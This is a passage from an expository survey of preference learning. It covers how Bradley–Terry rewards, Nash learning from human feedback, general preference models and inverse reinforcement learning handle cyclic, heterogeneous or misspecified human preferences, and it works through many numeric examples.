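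They present this as a degenerate outcome in which the reward no longer ranks anything. It might be, but the reward would also stop ranking responses if the procedure had succeeded and only equally good responses were left. The procedure also lacks the penalty for moving away from the original model that, in ordinary RLHF, stops the distribution from shifting indefinitely. In a simulation of ten rounds, total excess loss and embedding error both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the size of the embedding.

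The other experiments measure both parts of the loss at different embedding sizes. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator share a common ranking, but each type also has some noise and a component that creates cycles when pooled. The real datasets are Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). Dong and colleagues turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and embedded the items with two pretrained language models.

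They plot the results as curves and don't list the losses. On every dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Since the best possible total can't rise as an embedding gains detail, this intermediate minimum probably reflects how they fitted the rewards. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, rather than looking for the best reward at each size.

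The curves also don't show how often real preferences form cycles. Agreement cost is positive whenever the log odds fail to add up, as in the example where majorities of 70%, 70% and 90% agreed on the same order. It can also be positive because of sampling noise if only a few people judged each pair.

### A game between two policies

If no reward fits, we could try to do without one. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the reward with a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't score each response separately.

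A model of pairs doesn't say which response to give, however. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe how NLHF turns this into a game. Two policies each produce a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. (In practice, a penalty again keeps both policies close to the original model.)

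Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Against the other two responses, a averages 1.2 wins, b 0.75 and c 1.05, so a Bradley–Terry reward ranks a first. But a policy that always gives a loses to one that always gives c. Without the penalty, the equilibrium mixture is 11% a, 22% b and 67% c. Every response wins half the time against this mixture.

The response with the highest reward is now the rarest. Increasing support for a response can also make it less likely in the equilibrium. If support for a over b rises from 80% to 85%, a's probability falls from 11% to 10%. This is because b, which beats c, now appears less often, so c, which beats a, appears more often. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity as a property of maximal lotteries, the voting rule that NLHF implements. RLHF doesn't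 have this problem, since more wins always raise a response's Borda count.

When one response beats every other, NLHF always chooses it. In the colour example it always answers blue, which the majority prefers, so the 40% who prefer red never get the answer they want.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question the objective itself. They argue that planning for an adversarial opponent is pessimistic, and that it isn't clear why a language model should do so. They propose a procedure without an opponent. It starts from a response x and draws a new response y with probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. It then repeats this step from y, and the long-run frequencies of the responses become the policy.

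They also measure how much is lost by keeping a reward. Their measure is the largest error in the best approximation of U(x, y) by a function of x plus a function of y. If this error is zero, their method, NLHF and RLHF all give the same answer. If it is small, the first step of either their method or NLHF is approximately RLHF, with each response's average preference score as its reward, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles. A developer whose annotators are nearly consistent would therefore gain little from the two more demanding methods.

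Horwitz and colleagues object that NLHF maximises an average win rate. A response that everyone finds acceptable can therefore score the same as one that some people love and others hate, and a policy that occasionally does something terrible can score the same as one that never does. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety without a statistically significant fall in the overall win rate.

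### Vectors instead of scores

A model that reads two responses together is expensive to use. To compare K responses with one another, it has to run on every pair, so doubling K roughly quadruples the work. General preference models avoid this by processing each response once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain that such a model represents response i by a vector vᵢ of 2d numbers instead of a single reward. The log odds of i over j are then

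vᵢᵀWvⱼ,

where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping i and j reverses the sign.

With d = 1, we can picture each response as an arrow from the centre of a circle. One response beats another if the second arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. Three arrows a third of a turn apart then form a cycle. With enough numbers in each vector, the model can match any pairwise frequencies between 0 and 100%, so it becomes a universal family for this kind of data.

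A reward can easily score one response above all the others, but a small model of this kind has trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. For example, a correct answer might beat three wrong ones that people can't rank consistently. With d = 1, the arrows for the wrong answers would all have to lie in the half circle on one side of the correct answer's arrow. But arrows within the same half circle have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that some such arrangements are possible once d is greater than 1, but that for any fixed d there are cycles for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

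Their own model adds a reward back in:

log odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

This follows because any set of pairwise log odds can be split into differences in reward and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero for each response. The table splits the log odds for the cycle from the NLHF example in this way. Each response's reward is its average log odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself, which gives 0.33 for a, −0.40 for b and 0.07 for c.

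| | Log odds | Difference in reward | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| b over c | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
| c over a | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.66 |

With three responses, the cyclic part has the same value at every step around the cycle. Here it is large enough to reverse the reward's prediction in two of the three comparisons.

The extra computation is modest. The model computes 2d + 1 numbers for each response, so the work grows in proportion to the number of responses. But the split between the reward and the cyclic part is unique only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues give all the vectors the same length and assume they point evenly in all directions, which makes the average zero. If a trained model's vectors don't point evenly, some of the overall ranking can end up in the cyclic part, and the reward alone would then be misleading.

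A developer also has to decide what the language model should do about the cyclic part of the preferences. Huang and colleagues begin training with the reward and gradually introduce the cycles, aiming for the Nash equilibrium of the complete preferences. With a small model, Gemma-2B-it, they report an improvement of 1.23% over earlier preference models on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge responses. They emphasise the gains in its category for ties, but a tie isn't a cycle, and a Bradley–Terry reward can represent a tie by giving two responses the same score. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the simpler model was limited by its inability to represent cycles.

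### Answering in proportion

Neither RLHF nor NLHF is designed to represent everyone. Kim and colleagues consider two responses, one preferred by slightly more than half of the annotators. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, both methods always give that response. If a few annotators change their minds, both switch completely to the other one.

Kim and colleagues want the probability of each response to reflect the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship, which means picking a person at random and giving their favourite response, is an easy way to achieve this exactly. No group can gain more than its share by misreporting its preferences.

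Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to work out what share of annotators holds each ranking. If half the annotators rank three responses abc and half rank them cba, every comparison splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them bac and half cab. No method that uses only the pooled pairs could tell these two populations apart, even though half the annotators rank response a first in one and none do in the other. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result by Qin and colleagues, that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses.

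Kim and colleagues therefore calculate all the sets of shares consistent with the comparisons and build a policy from them. Their policy guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. The table compares the possible shares with the choices of the other two methods, again without a penalty.

| | Five people and three colours | The cycle from the NLHF example |
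|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | Red | a |
| NLHF | Blue | 11% a, 22% b, 67% c |
| Possible shares of first choices | 40% red, 60% blue | 35–40% a, 15–20% b, 40–45% c |

In the colour example, the comparisons determine what share of people like each colour best. Nobody can like green best, because everyone prefers red to it. At most 40% can like red best, since only 40% prefer it to blue, and at most 60% can like blue best. These limits add up to 100%, so exactly 40% like red best and 60% like blue best.

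A proportional policy that gives red 40% of the time will often give an answer that most people consider worse than another it could have given. Kim and colleagues include a parameter that trades proportionality against choosing the response that beats all others, and the developer has to set its value. Their definition of proportionality counts only first choices, so a response that 40% of people rank first and the other 60% rank last gets the same share as one that 40% rank first and everyone else ranks second.

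## What is learned when no reward in the family fits?

Most methods for learning a reward can't indicate that no reward fits. Maximum likelihood returns the closest reward in the family, however poor the fit. The advisor's cycle is a simple test case. She takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 2/3, and no Bradley–Terry reward can match these choices. The reward learned from them depends on which pairs are in the data.

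### Two fits to one cycle

If the learner sees all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by their total wins. Those totals are equal here, so all three options get the same reward.

The loss of this fit is log 2, or about 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy when we use natural logarithms). A predictor that knew the true frequencies would have a loss of

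−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) ≈ 0.637.

The excess is 0.057, the same as for pooled comparisons that form this cycle, and all of it is agreement cost. But the learner also fits equal rewards, with the same loss of 0.693, to someone who flips a coin. For the coin flipper, those rewards are correct and no lower loss is possible.

Suppose nobody offers the advisor c and a together. The two remaining frequencies require r(a) − r(b) = log 2 and r(b) − r(c) = log 2. Some rewards satisfy both equations, so they fit perfectly, with zero excess loss. Adding the equations gives r(a) − r(c) = log 4, so the model predicts that she takes a over c with probability 4/5, while the true probability is 1/3. On that pair, the model's excess loss would be 0.51 nats, nine times that of the equal rewards.

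The table shows what happens between these cases and beyond them. The true chance of a over c is 33% in every row.

| How often c meets a, compared with the other pairs | Ranking | Predicted chance of a over c | Excess loss on the pairs seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | a, b, c | 80% | 0 |
| Half as often | a, b, c | 58% | 0.051 |
| Equally often | Three-way tie | 50% | 0.057 |
| Twice as often | c, b, a | 43% | 0.051 |

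The second and fourth rows have the same excess loss but opposite rankings. Option b would come first if the pair a and b were missing, and c would if b and c were missing. Whoever chooses which pairs to include therefore determines which option ranks first.

Missing comparisons hide the failure because the frequencies are constrained only when comparisons form a cycle. With n options, n − 1 pairs can connect them all without a cycle, and some reward fits any frequencies on those pairs, as long as none is exactly 0 or 100%. For 100 options, 99 pairs are enough to determine a complete ranking, which leaves 4,851 pairs unseen. Each further pair adds one condition that the model could fail to meet. Testing the model on held-out data from the same 99 pairs doesn't help. Similarly, if a dataset has only two responses for each prompt, an unrestricted reward can fit every prompt separately, so the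 model can fail only if it has to treat similar prompts and responses alike.

### When a wrong model gives the right reward

A model can therefore be wrong and still fit perfectly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a fit nevertheless recovers the right reward. Let R* be the person's true reward and g the true link from rewards to policies, so the person's policy is g(R*). The learner assumes a different link, f. With unlimited data, it finds a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

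- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so what the learner infers is equivalent to the truth.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The second, stricter meaning matters when a machine can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others. The table gives the conditions under which each standard model is robust.

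| The learner assumes | To recover the optimal policies, the person must | To recover the whole ordering, the person must |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Be Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Meet a condition with no simple description | Maximise reward plus entropy, with any weight on entropy |
| Optimality | Behave exactly as assumed | Not possible, except in trivial cases |

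A wrong β in the Boltzmann model does no harm because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. If we need only the optimal policies, the model also tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions remain the most common. The optimality model tolerates no mistakes, because each possible set of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent rewards. If a person's actions differ from the optimal set, the learner infers a reward from the wrong class.

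The Boltzmann model can lead to the wrong inferred reward when a person likes to be unpredictable. Suppose one street has a single restaurant worth 1 and another has ten restaurants worth 0 each, so the first street is the better choice. An entropy-maximising agent with a weight of 1 on entropy gains log 10, or about 2.3, from picking at random among the ten. Ignoring discounting, it takes the second street 79% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the second street is better.

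The second condition in the definition assumes that some reward always fits. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that when no reward fits, the result is undefined until we specify the algorithm. Their example is a learner that expects a deterministic policy but observes a random one. In some cases the result is fairly clear. If a person never takes an action that has positive probability under the model, most sensible algorithms will treat the action as very rare. But the theory doesn't cover the advisor's full cycle, which no Bradley–Terry reward fits.

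### A slightly wrong discount factor

Even a small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted, after discounting, when it leaves. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total discounted reward from a given starting state by the same amount, and doesn't change the behaviour that any of the standard models predicts. The commuter's two very different rewards, which fitted the same journeys, differed in this way. But the amounts cancel only if future rewards are discounted by the same γ that was used in the shaping.

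For example, suppose a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a direct train, which is worth 1 to her, or a slower route with two one-step legs, each worth 0. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 may infer that the direct train is worth 1, the first leg of the slower route −890 and the second leg +1,000. It then values the slower route at −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the inferred reward reproduces her choices exactly. With her real discount factor, however, the same reward makes the slower route worth −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10 and so favours the wrong route. If the learner's discount factor were closer to hers, rewards of larger magnitude on the two legs would produce the same error.

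A wrong belief about the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the slower route is now a single train that runs late 2% of the time, but the learner believes it runs late 1% of the time. The learner may infer a reward of 990 for arriving late on this train and −10 for arriving on time. These rewards average zero at the rate the learner believes, but 10 at the true rate. A reward that depends only on the state and action can cause the same problem, because the extra amounts can come one step later, after the traveller has arrived late or on time.

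In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that these errors can change the optimal policies, but they presumed that a small mismatch would leave the policies similar. Two years later, Skalse and Abate showed that there is no such guarantee. They measured the distance between rewards by removing everything that doesn't affect the ordering of policies, scaling what remains to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. Rewards that order all policies in the same way are at distance 0, and rewards that order them in opposite ways are at distance 1. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. (For the discount factor, there is an exception when actions never affect the next state.)

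These are worst-case results. A learner biased toward small rewards would probably assign 0 to both legs of the slower route, which is correct. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some rewards in advance may help. For instance, if only one transition can have a nonzero reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policy is best. But this works only if the person's true reward meets the restriction.

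The errors can also cancel. If a machine plans the traveller's next trip with the same wrong discount factor of 0.89, it values the slower route at 0 and correctly picks the direct train. More generally, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality differ only in their discount factors or transition probabilities. Planning with the learned reward and the learner's own assumptions then gives the action the person takes most often, which is the right one. The errors no longer cancel when someone corrects the assumptions but keeps the learned reward, or uses that reward to train a machine by trial and error in the real world, where the train is late 2% of the time.

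Small errors in the observed choice frequencies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If a person is almost indifferent, reversing all their preferences hardly changes what they do, so a little sampling noise can reverse the inferred ranking. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of potential shaping. In the advisor's cycle, likewise, the learner infers that she is exactly indifferent when every pair appears equally often in the data, and a small change in those frequencies then determines which option it ranks first.

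### Which misfits matter

We can't tell from the size of a misfit whether it changes the best choice. Suppose someone takes a over b 60% of the time, b over c 60% of the time, and a over c 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this, because the first two frequencies imply only 69% for the third. With all pairs seen equally often, the best fit predicts 72%, 72% and 87%. Its excess loss is 0.057, the same as for the cycle to three decimal places. But the fitted reward ranks the options a, b, c, in agreement with every majority, so a machine that picked the option with the highest reward would still make the best choice.

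Refitting the reward with different weights on the pairs can distinguish the two cases. In the cycle, this changes the ranking. For the person with frequencies of 60%, 60% and 99%, the ranking stays the same whatever positive weights we use. The fit makes each option's weighted total of predicted wins equal its actual total, so if it gives a over c a probability below 99%, it must put the other two probabilities above 60%, which ranks a above b and b above c. It can't give a over c a probability of 99% or more, because the other two would then be at most 60%, which would limit a over c to at most 69%.

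This check works only on pairs the learner has seen. It can't detect a problem in the version of the cycle with a missing pair, where the fit is perfect whatever the weights. It also can't detect a wrong discount factor, because the inferred reward in that case reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

### Four ways to respond

When no reward in the family fits, a learner could return no reward, report how bad the fit is, use a larger family, or keep a set of possible rewards. The table applies each response to the three examples.

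| Response | Cycle, all pairs | Cycle, without c and a | 60%, 60%, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the Bradley–Terry model | Rejected | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Report the excess loss | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Allow any random utility model | Each option ranks first 33% of the time | a beats c 33–100% of the time | a ranks first 59–60% of the time |
| Keep a set of rewards, with the smallest workable allowance | All six orderings | a, b, c only | a, b, c only |

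A statistical test can check whether the model fits, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' test for radars did. With 30 choices from each pair, a standard likelihood-ratio test would reject the Bradley–Terry model for the advisor, with a p-value of about 0.001. It would reject the model just as firmly for the person whose misfit is harmless, and we would lose a correct ranking. This problem gets worse with more data. With 100,000 comparisons among three options, an excess loss of 0.0001 would be enough for a clear rejection, though almost nobody would care about so small an error. If c and a are never compared, the test has nothing to check, and the best remedy is to offer that pair.

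**Reporting the misfit** lets researchers keep the learned reward while warning its users that it fits poorly, as economists do when they publish an efficiency index next to an estimated utility function. But users still have to decide what to do, and the measure doesn't show whether the reward's ranking is right. Measuring the misfit also requires an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which means collecting repeated choices from the same pairs or fitting a more flexible model for comparison. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward.

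**Enlarging the family.** Skalse and Abate describe several attempts to make behavioural models more realistic. Evans and colleagues allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate future, and Singh and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tried many models from psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, while more accurate models reduced those errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data but had serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be completely accurate.

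A larger family also gives less definite answers. If we allow any random utility model, we can infer from the other comparisons only that the advisor takes a over c between 33% and 100% of the time. This range includes the true rate, whereas the Bradley–Terry model's single estimate of 80% was wrong. For the complete cycle, the larger family fits exactly, but the result is a mixture of three orderings instead of a reward that a machine could maximise.

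To learn from imperfect demonstrators without assuming any particular pattern of mistakes, Kim and colleagues keep a set of rewards. A reward stays in the set if every demonstrator's average discounted reward is within a stated margin of the best achievable. These conditions are linear in the rewards, so linear programming can search the set.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions no earlier demonstrator tried and has a small enough allowance. They scale rewards to sum to 1 across all states and actions. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 state–action pairs and the new one spends 10% of the time on other pairs, an allowance below 0.1/50 = 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks.

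Kim and colleagues also bound how badly the truly optimal policy could perform under any reward that remains in the set. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small allowance, the optimal policy can't fall far short under any of these rewards. Even poor demonstrators can give a small bound if their behaviour is varied and the declared allowances are close to their real shortfalls. In some examples they construct, the bound becomes arbitrarily small, while a maximum entropy method and a method based on rankings still make errors of a fixed size.

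We can apply the same idea to the advisor by giving each option a single reward, with the best option 1 above the worst. If the three pairs are equally common, her average shortfall is 1/3 under every ordering, the same as if she flipped a coin. An allowance below 1/3 therefore leaves no reward, and an allowance of 1/3 or more leaves all six orderings. Both results correctly show that her choices don't support one ordering over another. Without the comparisons between c and a, however, the smallest allowance that leaves any reward is 1/6. It leaves only the ordering a, b, c, so the method is then as misleading as the Bradley–Terry model.

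The set can be empty in this example because we required a gap of 1 between the best and worst options. Kim and colleagues' scaling permits a constant reward, under which nobody falls short, so their set can never be empty. Too small an allowance may exclude the true reward and keep only rewards close to constant, with no sign of the error, while too large an allowance lets in almost every reward. Setting the allowance requires some idea of how far a demonstrator falls short of their own goals, which is hard to judge without already knowing something about those goals.

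## What does a fit show when the family can explain anything?

A poor fit is a sign that something is wrong with the model, but a universal family never fits poorly. Suppose two explanations from such a family predict exactly the choices we saw but attribute opposite values to the person. By Bayes' rule, the choices leave the odds between them unchanged. Any reason to believe one over the other must come from prior assumptions or some other kind of evidence.

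### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a behavioural model and infers the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what a learner can infer when the behavioural model is also unknown. The paper calls this model a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward together explain the policy π if p(R) = π. To give the learner the best possible chance, the paper assumes that it is given the person's whole policy.

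Their theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, we can choose the planner that returns π for every reward. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only by returning it for some reward.

For example, suppose a commuter always takes the bus to the office and the train home, and both vehicles always arrive. The table gives three explanations for these choices and what each implies for an assistant that books the commuter's tickets.

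| Planner | Morning bus | Morning train | Evening bus | Evening train | The assistant should book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the best option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bus, then train |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Train, then bus |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |

All three predict the commuter's behaviour perfectly. The indifferent planner would predict it just as well with any other reward, including one under which the commuter hates both vehicles.

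Observing the commuter in several environments, as Amin and Singh proposed, can't distinguish the rational commuter from the anti-rational one, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the commuter's choices unchanged in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst ticket can be worth 2 less than the best. If a reward R gives one vehicle 1 and the other −1, the assistant's expected losses under R and −R add up to 2 however it books, so it loses at least 1 per trip on average under one of them. An assistant that flipped a coin for every ticket would never lose more than 1 per trip on average. Without assumptions about the planner, the assistant can't improve on that guarantee by watching the commuter.

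### Choosing the simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't pick out the true pair, though we might hope it would exclude the indifferent planner, which looks like a trick. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Start with the shortest program for any pair that explains the policy. If we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward, we get a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For instance, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and add a planner that picks the highest reward. So each of the three is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation, whatever that is. (The exact difference depends on the programming language, and the argument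 assumes a language in which these steps are short.)

We can also negate both the true planner and the true reward. The resulting pair gives the person exactly the opposite values, but it is about as complex as the true pair, since a program that minimises the negated reward is no more complicated than one that maximises the original.

Under the first of these arguments, the true pair could still be much more probable than the indifferent one if it were the simplest explanation of all. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that takes 20 more bits is about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the pairs in the table.

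Their main reason is that the true pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the true planner and reward, we could calculate how far each of these choices fell short of the person's goals. The rational and indifferent pairs contain no such information, because under them nobody makes mistakes.

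This suggests that the true pair is complicated, but so is the policy. The conjecture depends on whether the shortest program for the policy contains the true planner and reward. It might, if the brain chooses by applying something like a planner to something like a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This is some evidence against a simple route from the policy to the true pair, though people may just be bad at finding it. Even if the conjecture is false, the minus signs remain a problem, because the programming language may determine which version is shorter.

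Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we penalise slow programs, the indifferent pair still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. We could require the planner and the reward to be equally complex, which excludes all three pairs in the table. But we could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair for the commuter's mornings and the rational pair for the evenings.

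### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can be weak. We can exclude the anti-rational commuter just by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. But other decisions about mistakes also matter.

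*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A learner that instead attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant with this reward might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

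Researchers have proposed assumptions that still allow people to make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person has one reward throughout a task but may plan further ahead in some states than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do, and points out that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators treated their policies as fixed. Assumptions like these exclude many planners, so we can infer something about the reward from the choices. If the assumptions are wrong, the fit has the same problem as any other misspecified fit.

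Shah and colleagues tried to assume less by learning the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner could also plan the same way everywhere. So they tried adding one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that we know the person's reward in some of the tasks.

They tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The 12 demonstrators were an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. A neural network served as the planner. The table shows how much reward an optimal agent would collect by following the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 demonstrators. The last column shows how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's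 actions after the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same.

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
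| Learn planner and reward together, starting from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with no assumption about rationality made the best predictions but learned an almost worthless reward. Its predictions were good even in grids it hadn't seen, so good predictions in new environments don't show that a model's reward is right.

Both of the added assumptions worked much better, but learning the planner had a drawback. An exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour beat the network trained on known rewards for all six demonstrators without noise, including the five whose biases it ignored. With the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however, the algorithm collected only 8.7% of the maximum reward, compared with the network's 91.4%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners will need both flexible methods and known facts about human biases.

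### Tasks with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The behaviour need not be an attempt to collect the reward. It can be a gesture, if people use it consistently. With enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best inference that the behaviour allows. Schwarzer and colleagues report that it came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test.

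This requires some way to know the rewards in the examples. If we knew them, we could see how the person's behaviour depends on what they want, and we would seem to escape the theorem. Suppose we pay the commuter €5 for every morning train trip, and the commuter switches to the train. A rational commuter who wants the money would do this, but so would an anti-rational commuter who hates money. When we label the trip with a reward of €5, we assume that the second explanation is false. That assumption is very reasonable, but it didn't come from the commuter's behaviour.

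The method also requires the training behaviour to come from the same distribution as the behaviour we later want to interpret. Researchers can pay people to play a game and record the points as the reward, but they have no such record of the reward for a choice of career. Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If so, a network that has learned how people err in games may give a wrong account of how they err in choosing careers.

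### Evidence other than choices

We could ask the commuter what they want. Their answer is very useful if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about this. Without that assumption, speaking is just another action, and an anti-rational commuter would give the wrong answer.

We could also change the conditions under which someone chooses. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares a person's ordinary demonstrations with extra ones in which the person is told to attend to particular features. It assumes that both sets come from the same reward, but that the person is more reliable about the features they were told to watch. The instruction adds information from outside the choices, though the method has to assume that the person follows it.

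Looking inside the decision process may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and is going by the odds, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In each case she acts rationally given her beliefs, but the two rewards are exact opposites.

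If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50% is trying to win, while one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 50% is trying to lose. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no labelled variables, so we would first have to work out what the activity in Alice's brain represents.

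### Counting selves

The same problem arises when we explain choices by several selves. Ambrus and Rozen showed that many such models can explain anything if we don't limit the number of selves. Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of orderings that explains every choice, but their method treats every choice as deliberate. If a customer misreads the menu and orders the wrong dish, the method may add an ordering just to explain that choice. An assistant could then take the mistake for something the customer values.

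Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, allows for both several orderings and errors. Her method chooses the number of orderings k that minimises

k + λ × (the number of choices that none of the best k orderings explains).

We add an ordering only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. If 1/λ is large enough, the method returns a single ordering and counts every choice that ordering doesn't explain as an error, as the Houtman–Maks index does. If 1/λ is below one, the method uses enough orderings to explain every choice, as Kalai and colleagues do.

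Liang adapts the example of the diner and the frog's legs to a restaurant with ten other dishes. When frog's legs are on the menu, customers usually choose the dish that is hardest to prepare. Otherwise they usually choose the easiest. They sometimes depart from both rules. For each number of orderings, the table shows how many of 1,000 choices we should expect to remain unexplained, and the total after adding a penalty of 100 choices per ordering.

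| Orderings | Unexplained choices | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 534 | 634 |
| 2 | 69 | 269 |
| 3 | 37 | 337 |
| 4 | 5 | 405 |
| 5 | 3 | 503 |
| 6 | Fewer than 1 | 600 |

The method correctly finds two orderings, and would do so with any penalty between about 33 and 464 choices. Without a penalty, it would use six orderings, four of which would represent only errors.

Liang proves that the method finds the right number of orderings under certain conditions. The proof assumes that a person has K orderings, makes n choices, and fails to follow the intended ordering with probability at most e. The orderings must also conflict often enough for us to notice. A clash is a set of K choices in which the person chose a different option each time and all K chosen options were on every one of the K menus. No ordering can explain more than one choice in a clash, so explaining all of them takes at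 least K orderings. The clash rate d is the number of separate clashes in a long record without errors, divided by the number of choices. If the penalty per ordering lies between en and d(1 − e)ᴷn, the probability of finding exactly K orderings approaches 1 as n grows.

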